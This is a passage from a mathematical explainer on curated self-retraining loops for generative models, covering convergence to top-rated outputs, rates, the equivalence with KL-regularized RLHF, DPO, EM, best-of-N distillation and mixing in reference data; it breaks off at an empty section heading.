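The KL divergence D(p*‖pₜ) is the average of log(p*(x)/pₜ(x)) over outputs drawn from p*. That ratio is 1/aₜ for all of them, so

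D(p*‖pₜ) = −log aₜ.

In the running example, where the top level set contains only A, the divergence starts at −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30 and falls to 0.036 after five rounds in the large-K limit. The total variation distance between pₜ and p* is 1 − aₜ.

It remains to show that aₜ tends to 1. The average of e^r converges to its maximum by Lemma 2.2, so outputs well below the top must disappear, because they would hold the average down. But this alone does not rule out that outputs just below the top keep a share forever. Zhao and colleagues close the gap with a simple bound. No output has a larger selection weight than the top-rated ones, so after t rounds no output has grown by a larger factor than they have. That factor is aₜ/a₀, which is at most 1/a₀, and hence

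pₜ(x) ≤ p₀(x)/a₀ for every output and every round.

If the top level set starts with probability 0.1, no output ever becomes more than ten times as likely as it was initially.

For any margin η > 0, Markov's inequality implies that outputs whose e^r is at least η below the maximum have total probability at most (e^(r*) − mₜ)/η, where mₜ is the current average of e^r. This bound tends to zero. Outputs that fall short of the maximum by less than η have at most 1/a₀ times their initial probability. Shrinking η makes that initial probability as small as desired, because each output below the maximum is excluded once η is small enough. The total probability outside the top level set therefore tends to zero, which completes the proof.

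Ferbach and colleagues instead show that in each round the top level set gains at least a₀ times as much probability as any wider set of outputs with reward r* − ε or more. Since the probability of the wider set tends to 1, the probability of the top level set must also tend to 1. One line of their preprint reverses the inequality by mistake, which makes it look as if the probability of outputs with reward *at most* r* − ε tends to 1.

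Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues strengthens the result by showing that the divergence never rises from one round to the next and strictly falls until the model reaches p*. (The preprint misprints "pₜ ≠ p*" as "pₜ = p*" in this condition.) Convergence is also uniform on the top level set, because pₜ(x)/p*(x) equals aₜ for every output x in that set. The rarest of these outputs is therefore as close to its final probability, in relative terms, as the most common.

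The theorem also allows a curator's ratings to fluctuate at random. For finite K, the fluctuations must have the same distribution for every output. In the large-K limit, the distribution may differ between outputs, and the loop converges to the outputs with the highest average of e^(rating). Zhao and colleagues note that their results carry over to models with prompts, where the model converges to the top level set for each prompt, meaning the best-rated responses to that prompt.

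### Which fixed point does the loop reach?

The fixed points of this loop are the models whose outputs all have the same reward. There are usually infinitely many, because the outputs can share any reward level and have any relative probabilities within it. The initial model determines which one the loop converges to. The limit produces only the outputs with the highest reward the initial model can reach, and it keeps their relative probabilities from the initial model.

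Fixed points below the top reward level are unstable. If a model that produces only B is altered to produce the higher-rated A once in a million times, it converges to A. Retraining does not change the relative proportions of equally rated outputs, so if a model that produces two equally rated images 80 and 20 percent of the time is shifted to 79 and 21, it stays at 79 and 21.

The loop can stay near an unstable fixed point for a long time. Suppose a model nearly always produces an ordinary output with reward 0, but produces a good output with reward 1 once in a thousand times and the best output, with reward 1.1, once in a million times. In the large-K limit, the good output has more than 99 percent of the probability from round 12 to round 23. The variance in reward is then close to zero, and the loop appears to have converged. But the odds of the best output relative to the good one still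 grow by a factor of e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 per round. The best output overtakes the good one at round 70 and passes 99 percent at round 116.

### The limit depends on the initial model

Selection only reweights outputs the initial model can already produce, so the idealized loop can approach but not exceed the highest reward among them. An image the model cannot make never appears among the candidates, so it has no effect even if the curator would prefer it to all of them. Two developers with the same curator but different initial models can therefore end up with entirely different outputs.

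This restriction rarely excludes a text entirely for language models, because they normally give every possible text some positive probability. *Faster WIND* (2024), which analyses repeated selection for language models, explicitly assumes this. The best text is then always in the top level set, but its initial probability may be extremely small. If a model gives a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) an average probability of one in a thousand per token, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even in the large-K limit, with a reward one unit above everything else, that text would need nearly 700 rounds to reach 99 percent probability. No real sample would contain it, so convergence to it requires the assumption of unlimited samples.

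A real network can also produce outputs that its predecessor never did, for example by combining features of several selected images. The theorem assumes an exact fit, which excludes this, so it does not show that real retraining stays within the initial model's range.

### How fast does the best output take over?

Neither Theorem 2.1 nor Theorem 4.3 gives a rate. For a model with two reward levels, one follows directly from the formula for H. Let Δ be the difference in reward. While the better output is rare, its rivals are almost all worse, and each round multiplies its probability by about

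K·e^Δ / (e^Δ + K − 1).

Once the better output dominates, the worse one faces K − 1 better rivals almost every time. Each round then multiplies the worse output's probability by about

K / (1 + (K − 1)·e^Δ).

In the running example, where e^Δ = 3, this late factor is 1/2 for K = 2, 2/5 for K = 4 and 1/3 in the large-K limit. The KL divergence shrinks by the same factor, because −log aₜ is close to 1 − aₜ when aₜ is near 1.

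| Gap Δ | Better output while rare, K = 2 | Better output while rare, large-K limit | Worse output while rare, K = 2 | Worse output while rare, large-K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ×1.05 | ×1.11 | ×0.95 | ×0.90 |
| 1 | ×1.46 | ×2.72 | ×0.54 | ×0.37 |
| 3 | ×1.91 | ×20.1 | ×0.09 | ×0.05 |

A small pool slows convergence more at the start than at the end. Early on, excellent outputs are rare, and the curator can't pick one until it appears in a pool. Later, when poor outputs are rare, any that appear are compared with better ones. With a reward gap of 3 and two candidates per pool, the better output's share at first grows less than a tenth as fast per round as in the large-K limit. Once that output dominates, each round still removes more than nine tenths of the remaining poor outputs.

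In the large-K limit, the number of rounds has a closed form. The odds of the better output grow by a factor of e^Δ per round, so reaching a probability q from p₀ takes

t = (1/Δ) · log( [q/(1 − q)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] ).

In the large-K limit with Δ = 1, an output that starts with a probability of one in a million needs 18.4 rounds to reach 99 percent (it has 98.5 percent after 18 rounds and 99.4 percent after 19). With K = 2, it needs about 45. The starting probability has relatively little effect, since starting at one in a billion adds only seven rounds in the large-K limit. The size of the gap matters far more, since reducing Δ from 1 to 0.1 increases the 18.4 rounds to 184.

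When there are more than two reward levels, the outputs closest to the top determine the long-run rate. Suppose every other reward is at least Δ below the highest. In the large-K limit, the odds against the top level set then fall by a factor of at least e^Δ per round. For finite K, the bound by Wei and colleagues on the ratio of two selection weights also gives a constant factor below 1, as long as rewards are bounded below as well as above. In the running example with K = 2, that factor is 5/6, and since −log aₜ is at most the odds against A,

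D(p*‖pₜ) ≤ 9 · (5/6)ᵗ.

Theorem 2.1 does not require such a gap, but without one, convergence can be much slower. Suppose half the initial probability is on the top level set and the other half is spread evenly over rewards up to one unit below it. In the large-K limit, the odds that an output falls outside the top level set after t rounds are (1 − e^(−t))/t, or roughly 1/t. About 1 percent of outputs are therefore outside it after 100 rounds, and about 0.1 percent after 1,000.

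The average reward has a useful bound even in this case. To handle fluctuating ratings, Zhao and colleagues had to prove that the average converges without the variance inequality of Lemma 2.2. Their argument uses the growth factors hₜ of the top level set, whose product can never exceed 1/a₀. If μₜ is the average of e^r divided by its maximum, and ratings do not fluctuate, then

hₜ ≥ K / (1 + (K − 1)·μₜ).

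As long as the average is well below the maximum, the top level set therefore grows by at least a fixed factor each round, which can happen only a limited number of times. In the running example with K = 2, this guarantees that the average of e^r passes 2.8 within 68 rounds, compared with about 9,600 from the variance argument.

### What if the curator always picks the best?

If the curator always picks the highest-rated candidate, the model converges to the same limit, but the speed no longer depends on the size of the gap. Picking the best of n outputs that were each already the best of n is the same as picking the best of n². *Faster WIND* uses this argument to show that T rounds of best-of-n selection produce the same model as a single best-of-nᵀ selection from the initial model.

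After T rounds, the worse of two outputs is selected only if all nᵀ candidates are that output, which has probability (1 − p₀)^(nᵀ). With n = 2, each round squares the worse output's probability, so 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and then 0.00000001. Under Luce's rule with K = 2 and e^Δ = 3, each round would only roughly halve a probability that small.

The beginning is still slow, because selecting from pairs can at most double a rare output's probability each round. If that probability starts at one in a million, strict selection from pairs takes 23 rounds to raise it to 99 percent, equivalent to a single selection from about 8.4 million candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that a single selection is unlikely to find the best output unless the number of candidates exceeds one divided by that output's probability. Retraining achieves the same result with small pools because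 each round starts from a model that produces the good output more often than the previous one did.

### When the best output is a single point

In a continuous space, a single point usually has probability zero. If the reward has its unique maximum at such a point, then a₀ = 0 and Theorem 2.1 does not apply. The average of e^r still converges to its maximum, so the outputs concentrate on rewards ever closer to r*. But every model in the loop gives the best point probability zero, so the total variation distance from a model that produces only that point stays at 1, and the KL divergence with that limit as the first argument stays infinite.

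A normal distribution shows how the concentration proceeds. Let the initial model be standard normal, with density proportional to e^(−x²/2), and let the reward be r(x) = −(x − 2)²/2, which is highest at x = 2. In the large-K limit, the density after t rounds is proportional to

e^(−x²/2) · e^(−t(x − 2)²/2).

Collecting the terms in x² and x gives −(1 + t)x²/2 + 2tx in the exponent, up to a constant. This is a normal distribution with

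mean 2t/(1 + t) and variance 1/(1 + t).

After 99 rounds, the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many rounds, because selection weakens as the outputs become more alike in reward. With a gap in reward, by contrast, the remaining error halves after a fixed number of rounds. Selection is weaker still with finitely many candidates. Once all rewards are close together, a round with K candidates has about (K − 1)/K of the effect of a large-K round, so with K = 2 the variance eventually falls as 2/t.

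More dimensions slow the process further. If outputs have d independent coordinates, each initially standard normal, and the reward is minus half the squared distance from a best point x*, the average reward after t rounds falls short of the maximum by

½ · ( d/(1 + t) + |x*|²/(1 + t)² ).

With 1,000 coordinates, the first term alone takes about 500 rounds to fall to one unit of reward. Rewards on real images are unlikely to depend equally on every coordinate, so this example only illustrates how dimension can matter.

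Researchers who fine-tune image generators regard this concentration as a failure. In *SIFR*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study models that are repeatedly refitted to their own samples, with each sample weighted by a nonnegative reward. If every fit is exact, k rounds multiply the initial density by the k-th power of that reward. When the reward is e^r, this is the large-K loop. They attribute the collapse of such training to the accumulated weighting, and limit how far each round can move the model from a running average of its recent versions. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) derives the limiting behaviour of a similar method, calls the outcome policy collapse, and adds a penalty to preserve diversity.

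## How is the loop related to KL-regularized RLHF?

Running t rounds of the curated retraining loop produces, in the large-K limit, the same model as a single KL-regularized RLHF step from the initial model with β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues point out this equivalence and call it surprising, because the loop only fits each model to the curator's picks, whereas RLHF explicitly maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty.

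### The RLHF optimum

The RLHF solution from the opening section follows from rewriting the objective

E_π[r] − β · D(π‖π₀),

where E_π denotes the average over outputs drawn from π. The KL divergence is also an average over π, so the two terms combine into one:

E_π[ r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) ] = −β · E_π[ log( π(x) / (π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)) ) ].

The expression π₀(x)e^(r(x)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. It sums to Z, the average of e^(r/β) under π₀, so dividing by Z gives a distribution

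π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z.

### Why t rounds correspond to β = 1/t

A large-K round multiplies every probability by e^(r(x)) and rescales. The rescaling factors are the same for all outputs, so after t rounds they merge into one:

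pₜ(x) = p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)) / Zₜ.

After t rounds, the loop's distribution is the RLHF optimum with π₀ = p₀ and 1/β = t. In the running example (e^r is 3 for A and 1 for B), three rounds raise the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.75. RLHF with β = 1/3 gives A the weight 0.1 · 3³ = 2.7 and B the weight 0.9, so the probability of A is again 2.7/3.6 = 0.75.

Stopping the loop early thus corresponds to a large KL penalty β, and letting the number of rounds t grow without limit corresponds to letting β shrink to zero. In that limit, both the loop and RLHF approach the initial model restricted to the top level set, if that set has positive initial probability. β also depends on how strongly the curator favors higher rewards. If the choices follow e^(c·r) instead of e^r, then β is 1/(c·t), so doubling c halves the number of rounds needed to reach the same model.

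### The anchor moves

A single round is itself an RLHF step. The next model is proportional to pₜe^r, which is the optimum for β = 1 when pₜ is the starting model. Every round therefore penalizes distance from the previous model, and nothing penalizes distance from the original one. In the large-K version of the running example, the two distances develop very differently:

| Rounds t | Equivalent β | Probability of A | KL from previous model | KL from initial model |
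|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 2.07 |

The five steps in the fourth column add up to less than 0.5, but the model has moved 2.07 from where it began. A developer who only compared each model with its predecessor would miss most of the drift.

More generally, if round s uses strength βₛ and then resets the anchor, the exponents add and the overall strength β satisfies

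1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + … + 1/βₜ.

If the penalty strength βₛ is the same in every round, the sum on the right-hand side grows without limit. To keep the overall penalty for moving away from the original model above some positive level, a developer would have to increase βₛ fast enough for the sum to stay finite. For example, if βₛ is 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never reaches 1, so the overall β never falls below 1.

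### Where does the equivalence break down?

It needs infinitely many candidates. With finite K, the result of a round is generally not an exponential tilt of r at all, so no value of β reproduces it. Take three outputs with equal initial probabilities and e^r equal to 1, 3 and 9, and let K = 2. The selection weight of the first is

H = 2 · ⅓ · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10) ≈ 0.567,

and the same calculation gives 1 and about 1.433 for the other two. The rewards are equally spaced, so an exponential tilt would multiply the weight by the same factor at each step up. The actual factors are 1.76 and 1.43. Selection from pairs separates the worst output from the middle one more strongly than it separates the middle one from the best.

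With only two outputs, the loop follows the same path as RLHF, because any change in their odds matches some β. In the running example with K = 2, five rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β ≈ 0.49 instead of 1/5, so the loop moves along that path more slowly. With three or more reward levels, the loop takes a different path to the same limit.

The RLHF optimum has, by construction, the highest expected reward of all models at the same KL divergence from the initial model. In the three-output example, one round with K = 2 moves slightly further from the initial model than RLHF does for the same expected reward. Its KL divergence is 0.0647, compared with 0.0636 for RLHF with β ≈ 2.45.

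A finite pool also limits how far the model can move. No output's probability grows by more than a factor of Kᵗ in t rounds, and averaging the logarithm of that growth gives

D(pₜ‖p₀) ≤ t · log K.

A small candidate pool caps how far one round of the loop can move the model, while RLHF and the large-K loop have no such cap. Suppose A starts at probability 0.001 and has a reward 10 units above B's. One large-K round moves the model by a KL divergence of 6.4, whereas a round with four candidates can't move it by more than log 4 ≈ 1.4. The small pool therefore acts as a regularizer, but not in the same way as a KL penalty, which allows the model to move any distance if the reward is large enough.

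The loop needs infinitely many candidates to produce the exact exponential tilt only because the curator compares them with each other. A curator who judged outputs one at a time, accepting each with probability e^(r(x) − r*), would also produce the exact tilt. In the running example, this curator accepts every A and a third of the Bs, so A makes up 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25 percent of the accepted outputs, which is the large-K value. However, the curator rejects most outputs if nearly all of them have rewards far below the maximum, r*.

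### What does the trainer need to know?

RLHF usually requires a numerical reward for every sampled output, along with that output's probability under both the current and the starting model. The retraining loop requires only the selected outputs, and Ferbach and colleagues stress that it doesn't require computing the model's probabilities.

Throwing away the rejected samples has a cost, which a comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO) makes visible. DPO trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, without a separate reward model. It rests on the closed form above. Taking logarithms of π* and subtracting for two outputs x and y gives

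r(x) − r(y) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) − β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)),

so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO adjusts the model until the win rates it implies match those in the data. If the curator follows Bradley-Terry, the pairs cover all outputs and the fit is exact, the result is the RLHF optimum.

In the running example, A wins 75 percent of its contests with B. The log-odds of that win rate are log 3, which is exactly the difference in reward, so DPO with β = 1 raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.25 in one round. Training only on the winners of the same pairs raises it to 0.145. Because DPO also uses the losers, it can achieve with two candidates per contest what the loop achieves in one round only with infinitely many. Pairs in which both outputs are B don't affect DPO's update, but they add more Bs to the loop's training set.

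Zhao and colleagues describe the loop as DPO-like because it shares DPO's preference model when K = 2, but they do not describe it as an instance of the DPO loss.

### Selection and refitting as expectation-maximization

The link between selection and reward maximization is much older than RLHF and comes from expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Suppose an output x "succeeds" with probability e^(r(x) − r*), and we want a model whose outputs succeed as often as possible. Success is the observation, and the output is the hidden variable. EM alternates between inferring which outputs the successes probably came from and refitting the model to those outputs. In the large-K limit, these are the loop's selection and retraining steps.

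The argument that this never lowers the average of e^r runs as follows. For any distribution q over outputs and any model π,

log E_π[e^r] = log E_q[ π(x)e^(r(x))/q(x) ] ≥ E_q[ log( π(x)e^(r(x))/q(x) ) ] = E_q[r] − D(q‖π).

The first equality becomes "at least" if q gives zero probability to some outputs that π can produce. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1, where q is the new model and π is the starting model. Its maximum over q is log E_π[e^r], the value β log Z found earlier, so the inequality is an equality for the best q.

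Now let q be that optimum for the current model pₜ, which is the distribution of the curator's picks in the large-K limit. Maximum likelihood then chooses pₜ₊₁ to make D(q‖pₜ₊₁) as small as the model allows. Hence

log E[e^r] under pₜ₊₁ ≥ E_q[r] − D(q‖pₜ₊₁) ≥ E_q[r] − D(q‖pₜ) = log E[e^r] under pₜ.

The first step is the general bound, the second holds because the new model fits the picks at least as well as the old one, and the third is the equality that holds for the best q.

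In the large-K limit, steady improvement does not require the loop's central idealization, that the model fits the picks exactly. The model may belong to any restricted family, and training need not find that family's best member, as long as the new model gives the picks a higher average log-probability than the old one did. The argument still uses the full distribution of picks, not a finite sample.

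A restricted model is not guaranteed to reach the highest reward. Suppose the model can only be a bell curve of fixed width 1, initially centered at 0, and the reward has one peak at 0 and a slightly higher one at 20. The selected samples almost never come from the peak at 20, so the refitted curve stays at 0. If the model could fit the selected samples' distribution exactly, the tiny initial probability near 20 would grow each round until it dominated.

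For finite K, the same argument with H in place of e^r gives a weaker result. H(x)/K is the chance that x wins against K − 1 outputs of the old model. The average of H under the new model is at least 1, so an output of the new model wins such a contest with probability at least 1/K. For K = 2, it beats an output of the old model at least half the time. When the model is restricted, this guarantee doesn't extend to models more than one round apart, because three models can each beat the next in a cycle, as nontransitive dice do.

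### From steady improvement to a global optimum

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton described in 1989. They mapped the procedure onto a form of EM to prove that, in certain circumstances, it is guaranteed to increase the mean return even when it changes the parameters by large amounts. They left open whether it reaches the best policy.

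Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended the idea to robots with continuous movements. Their method samples actions, weights each by a transformed reward, and fits the next policy to the weighted sample. With many samples, weighting leads to the same fit as picking. For normally distributed policies the fit is a weighted least-squares regression, hence the name reward-weighted regression. Peters and Schaal derived the update from the Jensen bound for problems with immediate rewards and tested it on simulated robot arms. After about two hours of training, a three-joint arm's motor commands were almost identical to the analytical optimum. They did not prove convergence to a global optimum.

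That proof came from Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. They consider an agent that moves through states and collects rewards over time. In every state s, one round multiplies the probability of each action a by

Q(s, a)/V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a in s and V(s) is the average return from s. With a single state and immediate rewards only, Q is the reward itself, and if that reward is e^r, the update is a large-K round of the loop.

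Štrupl and colleagues proved three results about it, assuming the policy can represent any distribution. First, returns never fall, and they strictly rise in any state where the actions the agent might take differ in Q. Second, the policy converges to an optimal one if rewards are positive and continuous, the state and action sets are compact (for instance, closed and bounded), and the initial policy is continuous and gives every action positive density. Third, with finitely many states and actions, the shortfall in return shrinks at least geometrically. For the running example, their formula gives a shortfall that is multiplied by about 0.53 each round, while the actual factor approaches 1/3.

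The second result covers a single best point in a continuous space, a case that the KL theorem of Ferbach and colleagues leaves out. Štrupl and colleagues use a weaker kind of convergence, in which the probability of every open region around the best actions tends to 1. This convergence does not determine how the policy divides its probability among equally good actions. In the loop, where rewards stay fixed from round to round, the initial proportions determine this division.

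Štrupl and colleagues also corrected an error about exponentiating rewards. Peters and Schaal required a transformation that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and assumed that any strictly monotonic, nonnegative transformation with a fixed integral would do this. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first always earns 1. The second earns 0 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, so its average is 2/3. Replacing each reward r with 3^r changes the averages to 3 for the first action and 11/3 for the second, so the second action becomes optimal even though it earns less under the original rewards.

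The same thing can happen in the loop when ratings fluctuate. If these are two outputs and the curator's e^(rating) is 3^r, the erratic output gains on the reliable one by a factor of 11/9 per round in the large-K limit, even though its average rating is lower. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the limit depends on the average of e^(rating). The loop is then equivalent to RLHF with the logarithm of that average as the reward. RLHF with the average rating as the reward would instead favour the reliable output.

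### Best-of-N distillation

Developers of language models have used a stricter version of the loop on purpose. Best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model selects the best of N responses, works well but multiplies the compute needed for every answer by N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to produce the best-of-N distribution with a single sample.

They first derive that distribution exactly. Assume no two outputs have equal rewards. Let u(y) be the probability that a random output of the starting model is no better than y, and v(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N is y if all N candidates are no better than y but not all are strictly worse, so its probability is u^N − v^N. Since u − v = π₀(y), factoring gives

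π₀(y) · u^(N−1) · [ 1 + v/u + (v/u)² + … + (v/u)^(N−1) ].

For long texts, where a model hardly ever produces the same one twice, u and v are nearly equal for all but the very worst outputs, and the bracket is close to N. What remains is an exponential tilt of log u(y), the logarithm of the output's quantile. Best-of-N sampling is therefore also a solution of KL-regularized RLHF, with β = 1/(N − 1) and log u as the reward. (Including a small correction for repeats in the reward makes this exact.)

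This reward depends only on how outputs rank, so rescaling the reward model doesn't affect it, though rescaling does change the speed of the loop. The reward also varies far more among poor outputs than among good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds 0.69, while moving from the 98th to the 99th adds only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make the method harder to exploit through flaws in the reward model.

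Since T rounds of best-of-N equal a single best-of-Nᵀ selection, the equivalent β is 1/(Nᵀ − 1). It falls geometrically, compared with 1/t for the loop under Luce's rule. With N = 2, five rounds give β = 1/31. The two numbers belong to different rewards, so they don't measure the same distance, but the distance itself has a simple form when repeats are negligible:

D(π_T‖π₀) = T·log N − 1 + 1/Nᵀ.

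The general cap of t·log K can therefore nearly be reached. If a curator always picks the best of four outputs, the model moves by close to log 4 in every round after the first, as long as it can still produce better outputs.

Experiments in *BOND* also indicate that the order of the KL divergence matters when the model doesn't exactly fit its target, the best-of-N distribution. The loop fits its picks by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the KL divergence with the target first and the model second. With an exact fit the order would be irrelevant, but a real network can only approximate the target. This order then favours covering everything the target produces, while the reverse order favours the target's most likely outputs. On a summarization task with N = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that the maximum-likelihood version lagged behind in reward quantile. They also found that an equal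 mixture of the two divergences did about as well on reward as the reverse order while staying close to the target by both measures. They then used the mixture in an iterative method that repeatedly resets its anchor, and reported better results than other RLHF algorithms on Gemma, Google's family of open models.

*Faster WIND* shows that repeated best-of-N selection converges to a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. Each player chooses a model, and their payoff is the average, over that model's outputs, of the log-probability that the output beats or ties one from the opponent's model. With a single fixed reward, two models that produce only top-rated outputs are in equilibrium, because every contest is a tie and both payoffs are at their maximum of zero.

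The theorem says more about a second version, in which each new model is a weighted geometric mean of the best-of-N distribution, the current model and the original one. Its limit solves the same game with a KL penalty towards the original model. Any such limit is, up to the treatment of ties, proportional to

π₀(y) · u(y)^(1/β),

where u is now the output's quantile under the limit itself. The strength β stays fixed however many rounds follow, so this version does not weaken its anchor as the plain loop does.

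### Repeated preference optimization

Iterated DPO has the same moving anchor. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), a typical round generates K responses per prompt, uses a fitted preference model to find the most and least preferred, and applies DPO to that pair. In that paper's experiments, iterated DPO outperformed training on a fixed dataset but used more compute. Selecting the most and least preferred responses breaks the exact correspondence with RLHF, because the log-odds of winning no longer equal the difference in reward. If the higher-rated response always wins, an exact fit would make the odds between the two infinite.

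When each step does solve its RLHF problem exactly, but the reward changes between rounds, the model after t rounds is proportional to

p₀(x) · e^(r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₜ(x)),

taking β = 1 throughout. Every past reward remains in the exponent with full weight. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) identifies the danger in this: if noisy preferences distort one model, it becomes the next reference and passes the distortion on. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes the opposite case. With a fixed reference, a preferred response that the reference almost never produces carries an enormous KL penalty, and resetting the reference at each stage keeps the penalty moderate. Both are right about the mechanism. The reset that lets a model reach good outputs far from its starting point also removes what would have pulled it back from bad ones.

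*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses iterated DPO as a series of KL-regularized steps from the current model, under Bradley-Terry preferences. It concludes that every step brings the model closer to the optimal one in KL divergence, and calls the process a contraction. The loop also gets closer to its optimum every round, but a contraction in the usual sense shrinks the distance between any two models by a fixed factor. An exponential tilt doesn't, because it never changes the relative proportions of equally rated outputs. The rate at which the distance to the optimum shrinks also varies. If the best output starts with probability one in a million and e^r is 3 for it and 1 for the rest, the divergence falls by 8 percent in the first large-K round and by about two thirds per round near the end.

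All of these results assume that a reward exists. No reward function can represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies iterated DPO and a related method under such preferences, and proves that the process can cycle without converging.

The retraining loop has the same problem. Suppose K = 2 and three outputs form a cycle in which each beats the next 75 percent of the time. Each round multiplies an output's probability by its selection weight, which is twice its chance of beating a random rival. The three weights always add up to 3, so their product is below 1 unless they are all equal, which happens only when the mixture is even. From any other mixture of the three, the product of their probabilities therefore falls every round. The loop spirals away from the even mixture, and each output in turn nearly takes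 over before the one that beats it replaces it.

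## What happens when reference data is mixed back in?

If every round's training data contains a fixed share α of reference data, the model no longer has to collapse onto the top level set. In the cases with a convergence proof, it settles at a compromise between the reference distribution p_ref and the curator's taste. The best maximum-likelihood fit to mixed data is the mixture itself, so the update becomes

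pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · H(x).

The reference stays the same in every round, so the loop has the fixed anchor that it lacks when it trains on picks alone.

Take the running example (e^r is 3 for A and 1 for B), with a reference that contains A 10 percent of the time, α = 0.6 and K = 2. Starting from the reference, selection raises the probability of A to 0.145 in the first round, and mixing pulls it back to 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.145 = 0.118. Over further rounds it climbs to 0.140 and stops there. At that point selection lifts A from 14 to 20 percent, and the reference data pull it back to exactly 14. With less reference data, the balance shifts towards A:

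| Reference share α | Final probability of A, K = 2 | Final probability of A, large-K limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 0.75 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| 0.6 | 0.140 | 0.271 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.368 |
| 0.3 | 0.373 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 0.805 | 0.866 |

Without a curator, H equals 1 and the distance to the reference is multiplied by 1 − α each round, so the model returns to the reference for any positive α. For networks that cannot fit every distribution, the proof by Bertrand and colleagues requires synthetic data to make up at most a third of the training set. Ferbach and colleagues extend the proof to any share of synthetic data, provided the best available model is close enough to the real data and the loop starts near that model. With a curator, the reference is a fixed point only if all its outputs have the same reward.

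### Reward rises and divergence stays bounded

Ferbach and colleagues prove two theorems about the mixed loop, both for a loop that starts from the reference. Theorem 2.3 guarantees that the average of e^r stays above its starting value. For every t ≥ 1,

E[e^r] under pₜ ≥ E[e^r] under p_ref + α²(1 − α) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref / e^(r*),

where Var_ref is the variance of e^r under the reference. The proof reuses the variance inequality of Lemma 2.2. Each model contains a share α of reference data, so its variance in e^r never falls below a fixed fraction of Var_ref. The curator therefore always has something to select from, and the picks always have a higher average than the model that produced them.

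In the example with K = 2 and α = 0.6, the guaranteed gain is 0.009, while the average of e^r actually rises by 0.080 in the long run. A separate lemma replaces α²(1 − α) with α(1 − α) in the long run, which raises the guarantee to 0.014. Both bounds vanish as α approaches zero, even though the actual gain is then at its largest. The cause is a crude estimate of the variance. Zhao and colleagues use the fact that the variance of a mixture is at least the average of the variances of its parts. For the large-K limit they obtain a gain after t rounds of at least

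(1 − α) · (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ) · Var_ref / e^(r*),

whose long-run value does not vanish for small α.

Theorem 2.4 limits how far the model can move. If α > (K − 1)/K, then in every round

D(pₜ‖p_ref) ≤ log M, with M = α / (1 − K(1 − α)).

The proof uses only the fact that H never exceeds K. If no output has more than M times its reference probability in one round, then no output has more than α + (1 − α) · K · M times its reference probability in the next. M is the number for which this expression equals M, so the bound holds in every round, and the average of log(pₜ/p_ref) cannot exceed log M.

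The condition on α requires more than half of the training data to be reference data when the curator chooses between two candidates, more than three quarters with four candidates, and more than 90 percent with ten. Even when the condition holds, the bound can be loose. In the example, M is 3, so the bound is about 1.10, but the actual divergence levels off at 0.008.

Other bounds do not need this condition. If the top level set has positive probability a₀ under the reference, then D(pₜ‖p_ref) is at most −log a₀ for every α and K, because the ratio pₜ/p_ref is highest for the top-rated outputs in every round and cannot exceed 1/a₀ there. The reverse divergence, D(p_ref‖pₜ), is at most −log α whatever the curator does, because every model after the first round contains α · p_ref. For α = 0.6, this bound is 0.51. For the same reason, the total variation distance from the reference never exceeds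 1 − α.

Ferbach and colleagues interpret their two theorems as counterparts of the reward and penalty terms in KL-regularized RLHF. But neither theorem proves convergence. Both would hold even if the model kept changing indefinitely, as long as its distributions had above-average reward and limited divergence.

Their experiment suggests that loops settle in practice. They retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a classifier's confidence as the reward. Training only on the selected generated images made the class proportions increasingly unequal. With two thirds real data, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Each round kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images. If each selected image came from its own pool of twenty, Theorem 2.4 would require more than 95 percent real data, so the loop was stable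 well outside the range the theorem covers.

### When does the loop converge?

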